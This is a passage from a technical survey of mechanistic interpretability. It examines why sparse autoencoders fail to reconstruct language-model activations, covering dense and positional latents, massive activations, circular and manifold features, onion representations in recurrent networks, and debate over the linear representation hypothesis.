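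Chughtai and Lau also found a case where positional information certainly ended up in the reconstruction error. Their SAE was trained on only the first 128 positions of each text. At later positions, the error grew until the reconstruction was worse than a random vector of similar length. The SAE had no latents for these positions, and the unfamiliar position embeddings also activated unrelated latents, such as a latent for arrows that became active on the word fragment "leep". When an SAE fails to capture dense information, the labels of other latents can therefore be wrong too.

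This failure came from short training texts rather than a sparsity budget, and it may matter little for newer models. Chughtai and Lau note that SAEs for Pythia don't seem to have the problem. Pythia encodes position by rotating vectors inside attention instead of adding an embedding to the input. Gemma 2 also uses rotations, but Sun and colleagues found position latents throughout it, so models appear to form positional directions even without position embeddings.

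### Training dense latents away

Another response is to treat dense latents as artefacts and penalise them. Rajamanoharan, McDougall and Smith tried this in *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs* (2025), one of several results that Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published together. They start from the observation that an L0 penalty depends only on how many latents are active on average. Ten latents active on 1% of tokens cost as much as one active on 10%. If $p_i$ is the share of tokens on which latent $i$ is active, their penalty adds a quadratic term to the usual one:

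$$S = \lambda \sum_i p_i\Big(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\Big).$$

The constant $p_0$ sets the frequency at which the second term starts to dominate. With $p_0 = 0.1$, the penalty per activation is six times the L0 penalty alone for a latent active on half of all tokens, and 1% higher than the L0 penalty alone for a latent active on one token in a thousand.

They tested this at layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, with SAEs of about 131,000 latents. The penalty removed nearly all the dense latents and made reconstruction at a given L0 only slightly worse. To compare interpretability, they weighted each latent's score by how often the latent is active, because an uninterpretable latent does more harm if it is active on many tokens. By that measure, SAEs trained with the penalty tended to be more interpretable than standard JumpReLU SAEs. At every level of sparsity, latents were less interpretable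 the more often they were active.

The loss in reconstruction may be small because the dense latents explained little variance that other latents couldn't. Alternatively, the SAE may still represent the same information by splitting each former dense latent into several less frequent ones, as happens with position in GPT-2. Smith and colleagues raise this second possibility and describe it as potentially "sweeping the problem under the rug". A commenter objected that the dense latents might be directions of a dense subspace or of a common multidimensional feature, in which case splitting them would improve interpretability scores while making the dictionary less faithful to the model. The reply conceded that this was plausible and called the penalty a proof of concept.

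Under either explanation, the penalty moved little variance into the reconstruction error. This is evidence that suites trained with a similar penalty, such as Google's SAEs for Gemma 3, do not have a much larger error because of it. However, directions with little variance can still be important. The nullspace latents are an example of the reverse, since the directions that affect next-token scores least hold a substantial part of the activation's length.

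### Massive activations

A direction can also carry most of the variance without being dense. In the models that Delisle and Tan studied, massive activations put most of the variance along one direction, but in some of these models those activations occur almost only at the first token. Leaving out that token reduces the direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but in Qwen-2.5-7B the share is still 99.7%.

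Whether or not the direction is dense, it is far too strong for an SAE to leave out, and less than 0.3% of the total reconstruction error lies along it. The direction causes a different problem, because training a TopK SAE does not favor representing it with a single latent. Several partly aligned latents do equally well if their other components cancel, and Delisle and Tan found between 38 and 106 such latents per SAE. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 latents active on tokens with massive activations were at least slightly aligned with the direction.

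Their main claim is that the dominant direction undermines both of the usual ways to evaluate an SAE. It inflates the variance explained, and it distorts ablation, which removes one latent at a time and measures how much worse the model performs. The latents that ablation ranks as important are mostly those that help to reconstruct the dominant direction, and each training run uses a different set of latents to do this. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in an SAE trained from another seed. Adding a small L1 penalty to the TopK objective raised the share of matched latents from 6% to 95%, because the penalty is larger for a roundabout combination of latents than for a single aligned one.

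The proposed remedy is to subtract the dominant direction from the activation, train the SAE on the rest, and add the direction back to the reconstruction. This tests how much error one strong direction causes by taking up the SAE's limited capacity. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the error outside that direction fell by 34%, and nearly all of that gain remained after one of the SAE's 64 latents was removed to offset the extra channel. In the other models, the error fell by only 0.8% to 4.9%. So competition from the strongest direction explains a good part of the error in Qwen and very little in the other models, at least with these small dictionaries.

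### Does the error hold more of them?

Sun and colleagues studied dense directions that SAEs had learned, which are the ones least likely to be missing from a reconstruction. This leaves a gap in the argument, because we are inferring from the budget that the error contains other dense directions. If dense directions come in all strengths and an SAE learns the strong ones, the weak ones should remain in the error.

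Sparse autoencoders probably miss some of the variance even along the dense directions they learn. When Sun and colleagues tested for position, they used the activation's projection onto each latent's direction instead of the latent's value, because they suspected that the direction carries positional information even when the latent is off. If the values along a direction are normally distributed and its two opposite latents are each active on 10% of tokens, about 35% of the direction's variance stays in the error. If each is active on 30% of tokens, less than 4% does.

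Dorrell's theory gives a condition for what an optimal dictionary can leave out. Let a missing feature have the unit direction $u$ and the value $s_i$ on token $i$, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. With an L1 penalty of $2\lambda$ times the latents' total activity, every latent $d$ in the dictionary, with direction $w_d$, must satisfy

$$-\,w_d \cdot u \;\in\; \frac{\lambda}{\sigma^2}\Big[\min_{i\,:\,f_d = 0} s_i,\ \max_{i\,:\,f_d = 0} s_i\Big],$$

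where the minimum and maximum are over tokens on which latent $d$ is inactive. If the missing feature varies widely on those tokens, the interval is wide and the condition is easy to meet. If the feature hardly varies there, the latent can lower the loss by absorbing some of it. A "labrador" feature can't stay in the error next to a "dog" latent, since it never appears while "dog" is inactive. Position is different. It takes nearly every value whether or not a given topic's latent is active, so an optimal dictionary may leave it in the error. A harsher penalty widens the interval and lets more features stay out.

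The theory allows the error to contain dense directions but doesn't predict that it will. Sparse features that are independent of the learned ones can meet the same condition, and Dorrell derives that condition for an ideal encoder with an L1 penalty, which current suites don't use. The condition also covers only changes to existing latents. A separate result implies that adding a latent would lower the loss if the error on any token has a norm greater than $\lambda$, so with enough latents, even the omissions that the condition allows would shrink.

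The scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted is some evidence against this account, because its constant term hardly falls as the number of active latents rises from 32 to 128. If a few dozen dense directions made up that term, the 96 additional latents per token should have absorbed most of it, unless those latents kept going to sparse features instead. Any dense directions behind the constant term are more likely to be weak and to number in the hundreds or more.

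Hundreds of weak directions spread over the whole activation would look much like the isotropic noise of the deflationary account. Telling them apart requires showing that the error carries specific information. Indirect evidence comes from measuring how well a linear map predicts the error and whether an always-on channel beside the sparse latents reduces it. A more direct check would be to repeat the position test of Sun and colleagues on the reconstruction error itself. If token position could be read from the error of an SAE trained on full-length texts, the error would contain at least one dense direction.

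## The case that the error comes from multidimensional and circular features

Token position in GPT-2 is dense, and it also follows a curve through several dimensions. A curved feature can be hard for an SAE to reconstruct even when it is rare. If models have many such features, the gaps between points on the curves and the directions of the nearest latents could make up much of the reconstruction error.

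### When a feature needs more than one dimension

Any two features span a plane, so finding a plane in a model's activations proves little. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, define what would count. (The paper came out some months before Engels, Smith and Tegmark's decomposition of the error.) A feature is a function $f$ from some subset of the model's inputs to $\mathbb{R}^{d_f}$. It is reducible if a rotation and a shift can split it into parts $a$ and $b$ that meet either of two conditions:

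- The parts are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Engels and colleagues call this separable, and give the latitude and longitude of places as an example.
- The distribution is a mixture of two that never overlap, one of which has fewer dimensions. The breed of a dog would be a mixture if the model gave each breed its own direction.

A circle is irreducible because its horizontal and vertical coordinates are not independent and no line contains more than two of its points. The coordinates are not independent because fixing the horizontal one leaves at most two possible values for the vertical one.

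Real activations never meet such conditions exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come:

$$S(f) = \min I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\ \Pr\Big(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\Big).$$

The separability index $S$ is the lowest mutual information between the feature's two parts over all rotations. The mixture index $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of points that fits inside a narrow band, with $\epsilon = 0.1$. An irreducible feature should have a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$. Both indices are statistical, so these scores don't show that the model uses the feature as a unit.

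### Circles of days and months

Engels and colleagues searched for candidate multidimensional features using a guess about how SAEs represent a two-dimensional feature. An SAE with only two latents for the feature would have to activate both every time, which the sparsity penalty discourages. A large dictionary should therefore learn many latents spread over the same plane, and neighbouring ones should have similar directions.

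Engels and colleagues grouped about 25,000 latents from layer 7 of GPT-2 small into 1,000 clusters by the angles between their directions. For each cluster, they reconstructed activations from its latents alone and looked at the principal components of the reconstructions. Three clusters showed the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century, each in order around a circle. These ranked 9th, 28th and 15th of the 1,000 on a score that combines the two indices. An SAE for layer 8 of Mistral 7B also gave circles of days and months, with "winter" between December and January. But they inspected about 2,000 clusters in Mistral and found no other clear case. They can't say whether such features are scarce or their method misses them.

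They then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 weekday prompts and 125 of 144 month prompts correctly, Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143, and GPT-2 answered 8 and 10, which is roughly chance, although it has the circles. They found Llama's circles from the principal components of its activations on these prompts, without an SAE.

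The intervention moved the activation's position on the circle from one day to another and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average over the prompts. Engels and colleagues scored it by subtracting the logit (the model's raw score) of the new day's answer from that of the original answer, so a negative score means that the new answer has the higher logit. In early layers, the intervention worked almost as well as replacing the entire activation. At layer 8 of Mistral, the average score was −2.58 for a plane fitted to the prompts and −2.01 for the plane found through the SAE. The SAE's plane transferred better to layer 6, where it still gave −2.32, while the plane fitted to the prompts at layer 8 gave 0.029.

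So the plane carries enough information to determine the answer. But Engels and colleagues found it using SAE latents, which matters more for explaining the error. The best-known multidimensional feature is therefore largely in the reconstruction, and a circle like this one can only add to the error by being reconstructed imprecisely.

### A ring or seven spokes

The reconstruction's precision depends on whether activations fill the circle or sit at seven points on it. Engels and colleagues saw some sign that activations vary continuously, since "very early on Monday" lay slightly toward Sunday and "very late" slightly toward Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested this in three models and mostly found seven separate states.

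In Llama-3.1-8B, they fitted a ring through the average activations of the seven days and moved the layer 2 activation around it in equal steps. The model's output hardly changed while the activation was near a day, but changed quickly between days. Time of day shifted activations around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days, and phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. When the model had to predict an hour, moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a direction off the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours.

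Prompts that left the day uncertain between two options didn't produce activations in the gaps between days either. As prompts moved from "always on Monday" towards an even split, activations moved inwards along one day's spoke, ending up 21% to 27% closer to the centre. An ordinary latent can represent this with a smaller value.

If Gupta and colleagues are right, the weekday circle is arguably reducible under the strict definition. Each day's points lie on a line from the centre that contains no other day's points, so the circle is a mixture of seven one-dimensional features in the same plane. An SAE could reconstruct it without error by giving each day its own latent and activating one at a time.

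In natural text, the preceding words shift all seven days together. After Gupta and colleagues subtracted that shift, activations for the same day varied by 0.23 of the ring's radius. A latent with a fixed value would therefore still leave an error of about 5% of the squared radius, or less if its value could follow the variation along the line from the ring's center to that day.

This evidence has limits. Part of the step-like pattern comes from the scores the model gives to the names of the days, and it's unclear how reliably low sensitivity identifies states that the model normally occupies. Weekdays are also discrete, so continuous features such as colour or temperature could behave differently.

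### What a filled circle costs

Suppose a feature does fill its circle evenly. Take a circle of radius 1 and $n$ evenly spaced latents, and let the SAE activate only the nearest one, at the best possible size. A point at an angle $\varphi$ from that latent leaves a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$. Since $\varphi$ varies evenly between $-\pi/n$ and $\pi/n$, the mean squared error is

$$\frac{1}{2} - \frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{4\pi/n}.$$

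This comes to about 0.18 for 4 latents, 0.05 for 8 and 0.013 for 16. The circle's variance is 1, so these are also the fractions of the feature's variance that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

Four latents are enough to reconstruct a circle exactly if the SAE can activate two of them at once. They point in the positive and negative directions of two perpendicular axes, and any point on the circle is a weighted sum of two of them. A circle therefore leaves error only when the sparsity constraint keeps the SAE from activating a second latent for it.

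Circular features are a poor explanation for the constant in Gao and colleagues' scaling law. If every feature in an activation were a circle, and the SAE had eight latents for each circle and activated one of them, the total FVU from this source would be 5%. The constant is about four times as large. It also doesn't shrink as the dictionary gets wider, whereas the error on a circle falls to about a quarter each time the number of latents for that circle doubles.

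Features with more dimensions are a better candidate. If a feature's values spread evenly over a sphere in six dimensions, twelve latents along the positive and negative axes leave about half of its variance in the error with one latent active. The same twelve leave 2% of a circle. Covering a surface of $D$ dimensions with $n$ latents reduces the squared error only as $n^{-2/D}$, so a wider dictionary helps less and less as $D$ grows. (This kind of error would look non-linear in a prediction test even though the feature lies in a linear subspace, because a linear map of the activation predicts only about 5% of the error that eight latents leave on a circle.)

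An L1 penalty also favors covering the circle with many latents. Two perpendicular latents can reconstruct every point, but their values add up to about 1.27 on average. A single latent that points at the target reconstructs it with a value of 1. In toy experiments by Engels and colleagues, an SAE with two latents used both on every point of a circle. With ten latents, the SAE spread them around the circle and activated only some at a time.

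### When latents pile up on common manifolds

Every latent an SAE spends on covering a circle is one it can't use for another feature. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, work out how bad this could get. (A manifold here is a smooth curve or surface, such as a circle or a sphere.) They assume that features occupy perpendicular subspaces and that each latent serves one feature. Training then amounts to dividing $N$ latents among the features so as to minimise

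$$\sum_i p_i\, L(n_i), \qquad p_i \propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}, \quad L(n) \propto n^{-\beta}, \quad \sum_i n_i = N.$$

$p_i$ is the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature, and $n_i$ is the number of latents allocated to it. $L$ is the loss on a feature, including the sparsity penalty. A large $\alpha$ means that frequency drops quickly from common features to rare ones, and a small $\beta$ means that extra latents on a manifold keep reducing the loss by small amounts.

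At the optimum, one more latent must be worth the same on every feature that has any. This gives

$$n_i \propto i^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{1+\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, then $\gamma$ is below 1 and the number of features the SAE learns grows in proportion to its number of latents, $N$. If $\beta$ is less than $\alpha$, the most common manifolds take up a fixed share of the latents however large $N$ becomes, and the number of learned features grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.05$, for instance, the most common feature takes up about a third of the latents, and an SAE with ten times as many latents learns only five times as many features. A single manifold can have this effect even when all the other features are discrete. In one such simulation, an SAE with 100 million latents learned only 3 million features.

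In this regime, manifolds would increase the error indirectly. The SAE would use more and more latents to reconstruct them in finer detail, so rare one-dimensional features would lose their latents and end up in the error. The total loss would fall as $N^{-\beta}$. At $\beta = 0.05$, halving it would take about a million times as many latents, so the loss would look constant over any practical range of sizes. This seems the most promising way that multidimensional features might explain Gao and colleagues' curve.

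Nobody knows the real values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two SAEs for Gemma 2 by frequency and found that frequency fell as a power of rank, with exponents of 0.57 and 0.74. From this they suggest an $\alpha$ of 0.5 to 0.7. But under their own definition the exponent is $1 + \alpha$, so those numbers would make $\alpha$ negative, which is in the harmless range. Neither reading is strong evidence, because latents don't match features one to one. They also trained SAEs on hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions and measured a $\beta$ of about 0.05. The loss on those spheres kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents.

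But when they let the points vary in distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. This happened with both ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs. It is probably because a latent uses a threshold to cover a small section of a manifold, and a fixed threshold selects a wider section at greater distances. With a threshold of 0.45, a latent becomes active within 26 degrees of its direction for points at distance 0.5, but within 77 degrees for points at distance 2. A set of latents that tiles the manifold finely at one distance is therefore too coarse, or leaves holes, at another.

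Real features probably do vary in this way. The circles in GPT-2 have an intensity direction that changes their radius, making the whole shape resemble a cone. Michaud and colleagues consider this the strongest argument that manifolds do no such harm in practice. They also checked published SAEs for a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B for latents packed onto one manifold, which should have almost identical neighbours. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to another latent, and in the one SAE they examined closely, these latents had all stopped activating. They leave open which regime real SAEs are in.

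### A curve for counting characters

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) gives the most detailed account of a curved feature. It traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, handles text with a fixed line width. The model has to predict where each line will break, although it receives only tokens and not an image of the page. The study used a crosscoder with 10 million latents. A crosscoder is a relative of the SAE that works across several layers.

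Ten latents tracked the number of characters since the last line break, each over its own range. For example, one was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from 45 to 65. The ranges were wider at higher counts, and for most counts two latents were active at once. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. The ten latents reconstructed all 150 averages closely, though the reconstructed curve had slight kinks near the latents' directions.

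The extra dimensions are useful to the model because 150 counts along a straight line would need either huge values at the far end or tiny gaps between neighbouring counts, and a curve avoids both. A curve also lets the model compare two numbers by rotation. Certain attention heads rotate the curve for the current count to line up, at a slight offset, with a similar curve for the line width, so the match is strongest when the line of text is nearly full. Several heads with different offsets together give an estimate of the characters remaining.

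Interventions support this account. Removing the six-dimensional subspace substantially worsened predictions only where the next token was a line break. Replacing only the count within that subspace changed whether the model broke the line.

This result is mixed evidence that curved features cause the error. It shows that a capable model computes with such features and that they aren't limited to calendar words. But the curve has only one intrinsic dimension, and a large dictionary covered it with ten latents. If most curved features resemble it, they should add little to the error.

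### How ordinary SAEs divide a manifold

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) compared five SAE designs on features such as age, temperature, colour and years, at layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B and with L0 between 64 and 256. In the ideal case, which they call capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the manifold's subspace and is active whenever the feature is. They prove that an ideal sparse code achieves capture for a subspace of $k$ dimensions if its dictionary contains $k$ latents that span the subspace, the reconstruction error is low, and no two latents have a cosine similarity of $1/(2k-1)$ or more. A circle spans two dimensions, so its limit is one third. Eight latents spaced evenly around a circle exceed this limit, since neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.71.

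None of the designs achieved capture. When Bhalla and colleagues added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance, the explained share kept rising well after the latents outnumbered the manifold's dimensions. They call this dilution, meaning that many partly redundant latents respond to overlapping sections of the manifold. Among the latents for calendar years, some responded to years ending in a particular digit, while others indicated the decade.

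Dilution should raise the error somewhere, because a feature that needs two latents may occupy many more, leaving fewer for everything else. However, Bhalla and colleagues analysed only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance, and those SAEs preserved the geometry. Their results show that SAEs use more latents than necessary to reconstruct manifolds, but don't show that manifolds end up in the error.

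### Why a linear subspace may be enough

Some researchers object that none of this threatens linear methods, because a circle still lies in a plane. Engels and colleagues concede in a footnote that their features are linear in the sense that a low-dimensional subspace contains them. A linear map recovers the position on a circle as two coordinates. A linear probe on Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted the character count with an $R^2$ of 0.985 after layer 1, and the successful interventions in both studies changed only the contents of a small subspace or of its average surroundings.

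The objection is sound, and it limits how much of the error this account can explain. An SAE with enough active latents can reconstruct any feature that lies in a small subspace, so the error from such features should shrink as L0 rises. Gao and colleagues' constant hardly shrinks, which is evidence against this account, as it was against the explanation based on a few dense directions. Dictionaries whose latents each have several dimensions would test this account more directly.

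The objection doesn't justify interpreting latents one at a time. Knowing that a latent is active between 35 and 55 characters explains little about how the model compares a count with a line width. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* reports that automatic labels for such latents in open models often miss their role in counting. Gurnee and colleagues describe the many small pieces as a "complexity tax" on interpretation.

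Avoiding that tax requires knowing which latents belong together. Bhalla and colleagues tested this on colours, days and temperature, with three latents for each. Grouping the latents by similarity of direction, as Engels and colleagues had done to find their circles, gave incorrect groups. Grouping them by how often they are active together did better. Nine latents are a small sample, but the result suggests that the search in GPT-2 and Mistral may have missed many manifolds. Linear methods also depend on knowing what to look for. Gurnee and colleagues could fit their curve because they knew the character count for every token, but nobody has the correct values for a variable they haven't thought to measure.

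## The case that the error holds non-linear representations

The weekday circle lies in a plane, so two fixed directions are enough to read it. If a model also holds information that can't be read using any fixed directions, someone who relies on an SAE's labels could miss it even when the dictionary contains every direction the model uses.

Researchers use "non-linear" in several senses. A feature's values may lie on a curve inside a subspace, as the weekdays do. The model may also compute a feature as a non-linear function of other features. In an example from Işık (2026), an MLP detects "Michael" and "Jordan" together and adds a "plays basketball" direction to the activation. Detecting the pair takes a non-linear step, but the result is an ordinary direction that an SAE can learn. In a non-linear representation, the activation contains the information, but it can't be read along any fixed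 direction.

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, tested how much of the reconstruction error comes from combinations of features. After training a TopK SAE with 50,000 latents on a middle layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, Claflin trained a second model to predict the SAE's error from a weighted sum of the latents' values plus products of pairs. This reduced the error by 23.4%, but 95.5% of the correction came from the weighted sum and only 4.5% from the products. The decoder is already a weighted sum of this kind, so most of the gain probably reflects a poor fit in the SAE, which Claflin had cut to 250 active latents for this comparison. But when Claflin trained everything together, the products alone achieved about a sixth of the total improvement in the model's predictions. Even then, a product of two latents that predicts a fixed direction in the error is a computed feature, not a non-linear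 representation.

### The onion code

The best-documented non-linear representation is in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Potts and colleagues, 2024). They studied GRUs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one token at a time and stores what it has read in a single state vector. Each network read up to nine random tokens from a set of 30, then a start marker, and had to output the tokens in the same order. At each output step, it received its own previous output as input. Networks with 48 to 1,024 dimensions all reproduced at least 95% of sequences exactly.

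The state at the start marker has to contain the whole sequence. Csordás and colleagues first guessed that each position had its own linear subspace. To test this, they learned a rotation of the state and assigned each rotated dimension to at most one position. They then copied the values in some of these subspaces from one sequence's state into another's, and checked whether the network output the second sequence with the corresponding tokens replaced. This worked in large networks but not in small ones. Subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens also worked in medium-sized networks, but not in those with 48 or 64 dimensions.

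| Accuracy of the edit, by dimensions of the state | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per token | 0% | 0% | 1% | 18% | 91% | 100% |
| One subspace per neighbouring pair | 1% | 1% | 54% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Onion code | 83% | 87% | 89% | 91% | 95% | 94% |

The gates of the small networks suggested another answer. A GRU's update gates control how much of each new token enters the state. In the small networks they closed gradually and all together, so each token entered at a smaller scale than the one before. Csordás and colleagues call the result an onion representation. In a toy version that they built, the state is

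$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{L} \gamma^{\,j-1}\, e(i_j), \qquad \gamma = 0.4,$$

where $i_j$ is the token at position $j$ and $e(i_j)$ is its vector. A token has the same direction wherever it occurs, and its scale indicates its position. Because $\gamma$ is below 0.5, the first token outweighs all the later ones combined. The network outputs that token, receives it back as input and subtracts it from the state. The second token then dominates, and the network peels off the rest in the same way.

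In this onion representation, the state's value along any one direction isn't enough to identify the tokens in the inner layers. For example, take sequences of three tokens whose vectors are perpendicular and have length 1. The state's value along the direction for "a" is 0.16, 0.56, 1.16 or 1.56 if the third token is "a", and 0, 0.4, 1 or 1.4 if it isn't. The two sets of values alternate, so no threshold separates them, and combining this direction with those of other tokens doesn't help.

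To test for an onion in the trained networks, Csordás and colleagues learned a vector for each token and a scale for each position. They replaced one token with another by setting

$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g\gamma^{j} + \beta j + b,$$

where $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ are learned vectors and $\odot$ multiplies dimension by dimension. In networks with 64 dimensions, this edit worked 87% of the time. With $\gamma$ and $\beta$ fixed at 1, which removes the learned decay, it worked 21% of the time. A linear probe that had to read the whole sequence from the state at once succeeded in 1% of cases, while a probe that peeled off one token at a time succeeded in 97%.

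Small size alone doesn't produce an onion, because peeling also requires the network's outputs to be fed back into it. When Csordás and colleagues trained 64-dimensional networks without this feedback, the networks stored neighbouring pairs in linear subspaces, and the linear edit worked 95% of the time. With feedback, an onion needs only 30 directions, instead of one for each of the 270 combinations of token and position.

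The evidence for onion representations comes from small networks, where the onion edit works and linear edits fail. In the largest networks, both kinds of edit work. The onion edit's scales can differ between dimensions, so it can imitate a separate subspace for each position, and its success alone doesn't prove that a network uses an onion.

### What an SAE would do with an onion

An onion representation doesn't have to cause reconstruction error. The state is a sum of token vectors, so an SAE with one latent per token could reconstruct it perfectly with at most nine latents active. The latents' labels would identify the tokens but not their order, which is encoded in the relative sizes of the latents' values.

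If the SAE does leave an error, even a tiny one could matter a great deal. With nine different tokens and $\gamma = 0.4$, a reconstruction that contained only the first three would account for 99.6% of the state's squared length but lose the other six tokens. So a code like this doesn't explain a constant error of 20% well, but it could make a small part of that error very important.

Whether the onion violates the linear representation hypothesis depends on how the hypothesis is defined. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) requires only that an activation be a sum of concept vectors. The toy onion satisfies this definition if "token a in third place" is treated as a concept with the vector $0.16\,e(a)$. It violates only the further requirement that a linear map can recover each concept from the activation.

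Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, treat these as separate claims and compare how many dimensions each requires. If at most $k$ of $m$ features are active, a non-linear decoder can recover them from about $k\log(m/k)$ dimensions. For a linear decoder, they prove that the number must grow at least as fast as $\frac{k^2}{\log k}\log(m/k)$. Leaving constants aside, 50 active features out of a million give about 500 dimensions for the non-linear decoder and 6,300 for the linear one. A model could therefore pack ordinary feature directions too tightly for any linear map to read them. An SAE could still have the right dictionary for such a model, and the error would come from its encoder, as in the amortisation gap that O'Neill and colleagues describe.

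### Is there an onion in a transformer?

The evidence for onion representations comes entirely from small recurrent networks trained on a toy task. Csordás and colleagues note that a network can read an onion representation's contents only in order or in reverse. They suspect that large language models could still learn similar codes, because these models have to fit an enormous number of features into relatively few dimensions. But attention gives a transformer direct access to earlier tokens, so no single vector has to store a whole sequence.

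The onion representation seems to have no clear transformer counterpart so far. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, September 2026) lists it only for a GRU. Most of the survey's counterexamples from transformers are circles and spirals, which fit in small subspaces.

The closest result may come from *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026), which reports that disturbing an activation's direction impairs different functions of the model than disturbing its length. This suggests that length has its own role, but one overall length can hold far less information than a sequence of tokens at different scales. A fixed direction can also control the length. The nullspace latents in Gemma 2 do this when they make a prediction less certain, and an SAE can label them.

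### The weak and strong linear hypotheses

Lewis Smith, a researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished two versions of the linear representation hypothesis in *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024). In the weak version, some or many of the features a network uses are directions, while in the strong version, all or the vast majority are. Smith considers the weak version well supported, but points out that finding many linear features is little evidence for the strong one, especially when they are found with SAEs, which can only find directions.

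Smith also argues that a network can have knowledge without representing it explicitly, which the philosopher Daniel Dennett called tacit representation. For example, a chess program might always move its knights legally because of a collection of circuits and heuristics, none of which represents the rule. If the program did store the rule explicitly, some other part would have to apply it, and we could ask how that part applies it correctly. At some point, the explanation has to end in machinery that behaves correctly without a stored rule to follow.

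Tacit knowledge is a good reason to doubt that a list of features could ever describe a whole model. It has less to do with reconstruction error, because it lies in how the model computes and not in the activations that the autoencoder tries to reconstruct.

The best reply to Smith is that linear methods keep finding directions that control what models do. In the discussion below the essay, Smith accepts this as the biggest reason to believe in linear representations, citing the direction that made a version of Claude talk about the Golden Gate Bridge and the directions that control whether models refuse requests. Representations that look non-linear can also turn out to be linear once researchers define the feature differently. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on Othello games, where linear probes for whether a piece was black or white reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, but probes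 for whether it was "mine" or "yours" reached 99%.

But linear methods don't always work. Lee and colleagues also list a study of two language models that found linear representations for relations between words that often occur together, such as countries and capitals, but not for rarer ones, such as companies and CEOs. The models may not represent the rarer relations at all, so the result isn't evidence of a non-linear code. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong hypothesis "almost certainly false" for transformers, but accepts that linear directions approximate many features well. Part of its evidence is the onion, which it wrongly describes as also coming from small language models. Smith later wrote that the essay should have been more confident and that the strong hypothesis is wrong.

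One counterexample can refute the strong hypothesis, but Lee and colleagues point out that the weak one is very hard to refute. Refuting the strong hypothesis doesn't show how much information the exceptions carry or how much of it SAEs lose, and we would need to know both to explain the reconstruction error.

### Why an unrestricted decoder can find anything

Training a non-linear decoder on activations is an unreliable way to look for non-linear representations, because the decoder may find properties that the model never computed. An activation may preserve nearly all the information about the text that produced it, in which case a sufficiently powerful decoder can recover the text and work out almost any property of it.

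Causal tests have the same problem, as Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) show in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. In the tests they study, an invertible map translates a network's activations into the variables of a proposed algorithm. The experimenter changes one variable, translates the result back into an activation, and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. Sutter and colleagues prove that if the map can be any invertible function, a perfect map exists between any network and any algorithm. The proof assumes that:

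- the possible inputs are countable;
- every layer preserves all information about the input;
- some activation at every layer can produce each output;
- the order of the algorithm's steps can match the order of the layers;
- the network solves the task.

They also showed that such maps can be learned in practice. In one task, the model must complete a sentence about two people with the name of the one who receives something from the other. The proposed algorithm had a variable for the order of the names. Non-linear maps matched this algorithm perfectly to Pythia models with random weights. They also matched it nearly perfectly to a 410-million-parameter model throughout training, even though that model only began to learn the task around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps followed the model's progress on the task much more closely.

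In another experiment, the non-linear maps failed when the test sentences used names absent from training. Testing on new kinds of input can therefore expose some false discoveries, as can repeating the analysis on an untrained network. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be. They find the linear results intuitively more convincing, though they say they can't formally justify this.

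The onion edit meets these standards fairly well, because a specific hypothesis about scale limits its form and it worked on sequences outside the training data. The result in *Non-linear Interventions on Large Language Models* (2026) is harder to interpret. Its learned non-linear edit changes behaviour more than the linear version does, but part of the effect could come from computation that the edit itself performs.

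Limiting the decoder can cause the opposite mistake. Csordás and colleagues also tried a non-linear probe, with a hidden layer, on the 64-dimensional onions. It recovered the sequence in only 4% of cases, although the onions contained all the information.

### What this account predicts

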